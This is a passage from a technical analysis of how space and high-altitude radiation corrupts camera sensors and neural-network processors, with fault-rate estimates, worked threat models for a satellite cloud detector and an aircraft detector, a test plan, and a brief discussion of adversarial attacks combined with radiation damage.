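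| Fault classes in the computer | Flipped stored bits, wrong results in lines and blocks, crashes | Satellite memory records, GPU beam tests |
| Rate of particle hits | 1 per second in quiet low orbit, up to 1,100 in the Anomaly, about 3 in an airliner | Hubble; dose measured on an airliner |
| Rate of lasting damage | 0.1 to 3 per cent of pixels a year in low orbit | Hubble, SWAP, BRITE, Hinode |
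| Rate of line and whole-frame faults | None | Not measured |
| Rate of processor errors | Flux times a cross-section of 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ cm² | Myriad X; for the tested GPUs, no absolute rate published |
| Spatial pattern in pictures | Hits cover about 7 touching pixels in random places; hot pixels are scattered, with extra close pairs | Hubble for hits; ground cameras for pairs; pairs in space not measured |
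| Spatial pattern in computing | 43% single numbers, 12% lines, 45% blocks | GPU convolutions in a neutron beam |
| Size | About 2,700 electrons for a typical hit, with a long tail; any value the number format allows for a computing error | Hubble, CoRoT, GPU beam tests |
| Persistence | One or two frames for a hit; until annealing or for good for a hot pixel; until reloading for a weight | ASTERIA, Hubble; reload time depends on the operator |
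| Correlation between frames | Lasting defects stay in place, and 0.2% of pixels are unstable | Hubble |
| Correlation between redundant units | Separate strikes under the same flux | Hubble for the flux; shared weaknesses not measured |
| Sensor and processor faults together | A damaged camera during every processor fault | Juno's 47th flyby as a hint; joint rate not measured |

Reported rates of lasting pixel damage vary widely because cameras and definitions of damage differ. Hubble's share of hot pixels grows by about 0.1 percentage points a year. SWAP gains about 6,100 hot pixels a year, which is nearly 0.6 per cent of its 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, although its team puts the share at well under 0.5 per cent. On two of the small BRITE astronomy satellites, the share of the detector affected by warm pixels rose by 0.0042 percentage points a day, or 1.5 a year, according to *The BRITE Constellation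 nanosatellite mission* (2016). *On-Orbit Degradation of Solar Instruments* (2013) reports that each quarter of a detector on the Hinode solar satellite gains about 16,000 warm pixels a year, roughly 3 per cent of that quarter's pixels.

ASTERIA, a small satellite that photographed stars, doesn't fit this range. *Demonstrating high-precision photometry with a CubeSat* (2020) reports that false bright pixels appeared in the Anomaly and lasted one or two 50-millisecond frames, but persistent hot pixels did not build up. The short frames may have hidden weak damage, because a pixel collects little dark charge in that time. This is another reason to define a hot pixel by the brightness it adds at the mission's own exposure time and temperature.

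For temperature, the BRITE team uses

$$D = G\,t\,e^{-E_a/kT},$$

where D is the dark charge, t the exposure time, E_a the energy an electron needs, kT the thermal energy and G a constant for each pixel. In a switching pixel, G jumps between several values. A simulation can therefore draw G once for each damaged pixel, let a small share of them jump, and calculate every picture from the same set of defects. Drawing new defects for each picture would remove the correlation between frames.

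The length of streaks also follows a measurable distribution. For Hubble's detectors, the probability density of a path of length ℓ through the silicon falls as

$$f(\ell) \propto \ell^{-4.33},$$

so paths more than twice as long are only a tenth as common. If the fit's published constants are in micrometres, it starts at about 66 micrometres. A streak of 50 pixels, each 10 micrometres wide, would then make up about one hit in 850. A simulation that gives every particle a long streak exaggerates the commonest case.

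Real streaks may also be faint. Particles that travelled 280 to 300 micrometres through three of Hubble's detectors most often lost about 60,000 electronvolts, which frees roughly 16,000 electrons, or 560 in each 10-micrometre pixel along the path. In a camera that reaches full brightness at 20,000 electrons, 560 electrons add only about 7 brightness steps out of 255. The same streak in a night picture with 16 times the gain would add about 110 steps. Modellers should therefore specify particle hits in electrons and convert them to brightness afterwards.

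The most favourable assumption the evidence allows for redundant units is that radiation strikes each one separately, though all are exposed to the same flux. Wang and colleagues warn that redundancy may remain vulnerable to common failures. Two computers that receive the same corrupted image will produce the same wrong answer, and two copies of the same software may share the weakness that turns a flipped bit into a dangerous command.

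Sensor and processor faults can overlap even if they start at different times. After a few years, nearly every picture from an uncorrected camera contains hot pixels, so most processor faults occur while the network is processing a damaged picture. Sensor damage may also make a processor fault more dangerous if it lowers the network's confidence in its answers, as simulations by Jonckers and colleagues suggest.

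### A cloud detector in low orbit

Take a camera with a million pixels, each 10 micrometres wide, so that the sensor covers one square centimetre. It exposes for 2 milliseconds and then needs 96 milliseconds to read out the picture. If the charge waits in the pixels during readout, particles can still corrupt it. The Hubble analysis therefore adds half the readout time to the exposure, which gives an effective exposure of

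$$T = 2 + \tfrac{96}{2} = 50\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

A sensor that resets each row just before exposing it would be vulnerable only during the 2-millisecond exposure, so it would take a twenty-fifth as many hits. Suppose also that the network runs on a Myriad X with a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ cm², the upper end of Badat's measurements.

| | Quiet orbit | Centre of the Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Particles per square centimetre per second | 1 | 1,100 |
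| Hits per frame | 0.05 | 55 |
| Pixels that hits affect per frame | 0.35 | 385 |
| Frames with a streak of 50 pixels or more | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Processor errors per hour | 0.0000036 | 0.004 |
| Damaged pixels at launch | Few | Few |
| Damaged pixels after five years | 5,000 to 150,000 | 5,000 to 150,000 |

The flux at the centre of the Anomaly is uncertain. Hits overlapped in Hubble's 60-second exposures, so the team estimated their number by dividing the total charge by the average charge per hit in quiet conditions. Protons in the Anomaly are slower than most cosmic rays and lose more energy in silicon, so the true number may have been several times lower. A small satellite with less shielding than Hubble could be exposed to a higher flux. The processor figure for quiet conditions is probably too low, because it uses a proton cross-section, which leaves out the few heavy ions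 among the cosmic rays.

At launch, particle hits should rarely change a decision, even in the Anomaly. If each of the 55 hits made the network mislabel a square of 5 × 5 pixels, at most 1,375 labels would be wrong, or 0.14 per cent of the picture. The decision could then change only if the estimated cloud cover was within 0.14 percentage points of the threshold for deleting the picture. If cloud cover is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent and all the errors add cloud, this affects about one picture in 700. Most hits would do less, since a typical one brightens its pixels by only about 5 steps at the daylight gain.

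Lasting damage is a larger threat. At the lower growth rate, the camera has 5,000 damaged pixels after five years. If each one makes the labels wrong in a 3 × 3 square, up to 4.5 per cent of all labels are wrong and about one decision in 22 could change. At the higher rate, the squares cover about three-quarters of the picture. Both estimates assume that the fault affects only nearby labels and that nobody corrects the picture.

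Temperature determines how many of those defects would show up in the network's input. By the earlier rough conversion from −81 °C, a pixel at Hubble's threshold for "hot" would collect about 700 electrons in 50 milliseconds at 20 °C, adding 9 steps of brightness. At 0 °C it would add about one step. The brightest stable pixels are more than 100 times that threshold, so they would still stand out at 0 °C. Warming Hubble's detectors to 20 °C repairs some of their damage, so a camera that runs at that temperature may also accumulate less damage of that kind.

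The computer's largest risk is probably its memory. An hour a day in the Anomaly at half the peak flux would expose the computer to about two million protons per square centimetre, enough to cause one Myriad X error every 500 days. The earlier estimate for a U-Net in unprotected memory was much higher, at nine flipped weight bits a day. If nine-tenths of those flips, or about eight, happened during the hour in the Anomaly, reloading the weights straight after each pass would remove most of the day's flips soon after they appear.

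That repair requires a clean copy on board. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, note that operators normally can't repair hardware after launch, and that a satellite can exchange data with the ground only while in contact with a station. If the only clean copy is on the ground, the fault lasts at least until the next contact.

### A detector on an aircraft at 12 kilometres

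The IEC (2016) standard covers avionics up to 60,000 feet (18.3 kilometres), so it applies to an aircraft at 12 kilometres. The nominal flux at 12 kilometres is the 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour used earlier.

That flux leaves out the charged particles that mark pictures. None of the camera cases provides their number, but dose measurements allow an estimate. *Recent Developments within The Cosmic Ray Extremely Distributed Observatory (CREDO)* (2024) describes a silicon particle detector on a flight from Prague to Manchester, at an altitude of about 10 kilometres, that measured 2.57 micrograys per hour. One fast charged particle per square centimetre deposits about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ gray in silicon, so the flux is at most about

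$$\frac{2.57\times10^{-6}}{2.7\times10^{-10}} \approx 9{,}500\ \text{per hour} \approx 2.6\ \text{per second}.$$

*The radiation environment over the African continent at aviation altitudes* (2023) found that muons, electrons and protons make up most of the dose in silicon, so treating the dose this way is reasonable. The result is still an upper estimate, because slow protons and heavier ions deposit more energy per particle. Comparisons with the ground are less useful. The dose on the Prague flight was 28 times the dose on the ground, while *Particle Camera MX-10 in Physics Education* (2018) reports a factor of about 15 for a similar altitude. Natural radioactivity in rock and buildings changes the ground value, which may explain part of the difference.

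If we round the flux at the higher altitude up to 3 particles per square centimetre per second, the same camera would have 0.15 hits per frame, or a mark in about one frame in seven. That is up to three times the rate in quiet low orbit. *Development of a cosmic ray detector using CMOS sensors embedded in smartphones* (2026) supports the general trend. Phones recorded more events in flight than on the ground, and more on routes at higher geomagnetic latitudes, although the team calls the comparison between routes exploratory.

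The number of processor errors per hour is much less certain. Three sources lead to very different rates at 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour:

| Basis for the estimate | Errors per hour at 12 km | One error every |
|---|---|---|
| Myriad X, upper cross-section for protons | 0.000006 | 19 years |
| Upper limit from the GPU beam tests, at 20 pictures a second | 0.000035 | 3.3 years |
| Cavagnero and colleagues' rate for a modern GPU | 0.015 | 67 hours |

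A threat model should treat the error rate as unmeasured, despite this range, until someone tests the actual processor. If the middle estimate holds and 27 per cent of the silent errors are critical, as they were for the 32-bit detector in the beam test, a critical error occurs about once in 100,000 hours. Certification rules for large aircraft limit a catastrophic failure to less than about once in a billion flight hours. Even under the middle estimate, a detector would therefore need an independent check if a single mistake could cause a catastrophe.

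In a solar storm like the one in 1956, sensor and processor faults would rise together. The middle estimate would rise to one error every 600 hours at London's latitude and one every 30 hours near the pole, where the camera would also have about 10 charged-particle hits per frame.

### A test plan

The cheapest tests should come first, because they show which faults are worth testing in a particle beam. Testers can first irradiate a spare camera with the proton dose it would receive in one, three and five years, and take dark frames at several temperatures and exposure times. They can then add the measured damage to clean pictures. They must add it before the software applies gain, fills in missing colours and compresses the picture, because these steps change how the damage looks.

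Testers should keep each damage pattern fixed for a whole set of scenes, as if it belonged to one camera. With 300 simulated cameras, there is a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the worst 1 per cent. The tests should use the operator's dark-frame correction, with dark frames as old as they will be in practice. A second run without correction would show what happens if calibration fails. Wang and colleagues recommend judging learned corrections by how accurately the robot estimates position and tracks its target. For a cloud detector, the equivalent measure is how many of its decisions change.

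When the Hubble team ran LAcosmic, a popular program for finding cosmic rays, on 106 dark frames, it regularly mistook hot pixels for particle hits, which inflated the hit count by 66 per cent. A simulator calibrated on such data would produce too many brief faults and too few lasting ones, so testers should compare several dark frames to tell hot pixels from particle hits.

The next stage is to inject computing faults, with both clean and damaged pictures as input. Single flips are enough for stored weights, but for faults in the processor's circuits, testers should also inject wrong lines and blocks of results. They should report each type separately so that others can later combine the results in different proportions. The processor settings should match those used in flight, since they can affect the failure rate. In tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, for example, matrix multiplication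 on a GPU crashed more often when it used the chip's special matrix units.

If 3,000 injected faults of one type cause no critical error, the true share of such faults that cause one is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying each fault type's share by its rate and adding the results gives λ_critical, the total rate of critical errors. Testers should calculate it separately for quiet conditions, the South Atlantic Anomaly and a solar storm.

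Only a beam test can show whether the injected faults resemble real ones. Chips for orbit need to be tested with protons and heavy ions, and chips for aircraft with neutrons. IEC (2017) explains how to choose a radiation source and convert the results into error rates at flight altitude.

The camera and the processor are hard to test in the same beam because protons hit the camera far more often than they cause processor errors. A beam of 1,100 protons per square centimetre per second hits the camera as often as the centre of the Anomaly would, but would cause a Myriad X error only about once every ten days. A beam a thousand times stronger would cause an error in about 15 minutes, but the camera would take 55,000 hits per frame. Testers can avoid this mismatch by irradiating the processor alone and feeding it pictures from the damaged camera.

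Measuring rare processor errors may also require many chips. To observe 100 errors at a cross-section of 10⁻¹¹ cm², engineers need 10¹³ protons per square centimetre. By the earlier estimate, a Myriad X fails after 4 to 5 × 10¹¹ protons per square centimetre, so the test would use up 20 to 25 chips.

### When to add an attacker

A threat model limited to radiation is enough when nobody gains from a wrong answer, or when nobody who would gain can reach the scene, the data or the computer. A cloud filter on a small research satellite may qualify. A satellite that searches for illegal fishing boats doesn't, because a boat's owner can paint its deck to fool the detector. Access to the weights also matters more as satellites become shared computers. Li and colleagues describe satellites that accept new software after launch, which helps operators but creates another route for an attacker.

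Radiation and attacks may also reinforce each other. Lange and colleagues note that published work on attacks against object detectors for space does not account for radiation, and suggest studying the two together. The linear classifier from the earlier comparison has a margin of 8, so an attacker who can shift its score by at most 6 always fails when the camera is undamaged. With 100 scattered hot pixels, the same attack succeeds for about 16 per cent of damage patterns, whereas the hot pixels alone change the decision for about one pattern in 30,000.

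The damage is equally likely to push the score the other way and make the attack harder. But an attacker with enough pictures from the camera could estimate the positions of fixed defects and choose scenes where the defects help the attack. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on a real camera. A suitable experiment would compare a clean camera and a damaged one, each with and without an attack. The attacker should design the attack once for the clean camera and once with full knowledge of the damage.

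Defences against radiation can also give an attacker new options. If a satellite discards every picture with too many bright spots, someone with a bright lamp on the ground might make it discard pictures of a particular place. The operator could easily blame particle strikes, so the safety case should include a way to recognise faults that recur over the same place.

### The objection about rare worst cases

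Random tests are likely to miss rare but disastrous faults. If a harmful pattern occurs once in a million pictures, 10,000 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but a fleet of 100 satellites that each take 1,000 pictures a day would encounter it about every ten days.

It is better to search for the worst fault within one physical class, and then estimate how often faults like it occur, than to adopt the full adversarial model. That model's worst case may be a fault that radiation will practically never cause. Some classes are small enough to test completely. For example, a sensor of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels has 2,000 rows and columns in total, so testing each one fully black and fully white takes 4,000 runs per scene.

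There are too many possible weight flips for that, but the gradient search that attackers use can find the dangerous ones. In the U-Net with about a billion weight bits and nine flips a day, any particular bit flips about once in 300,000 years. If the search found 10,000 bits that could each ruin the output, one of them would flip about every 30 years in a single satellite, or about every four months in a fleet of 100. The operator can use these rates to decide whether to protect those bits.

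This search can't cover every combination of thousands of hot pixels, and failing to find a harmful fault doesn't prove that none exists. Random tests and a search of the simplest fault classes are probably enough for a satellite that risks losing only a few pictures. For a drone that chooses where to land near people, the remaining uncertainty is a good reason to add a sensor that doesn't depend on the camera or its network.
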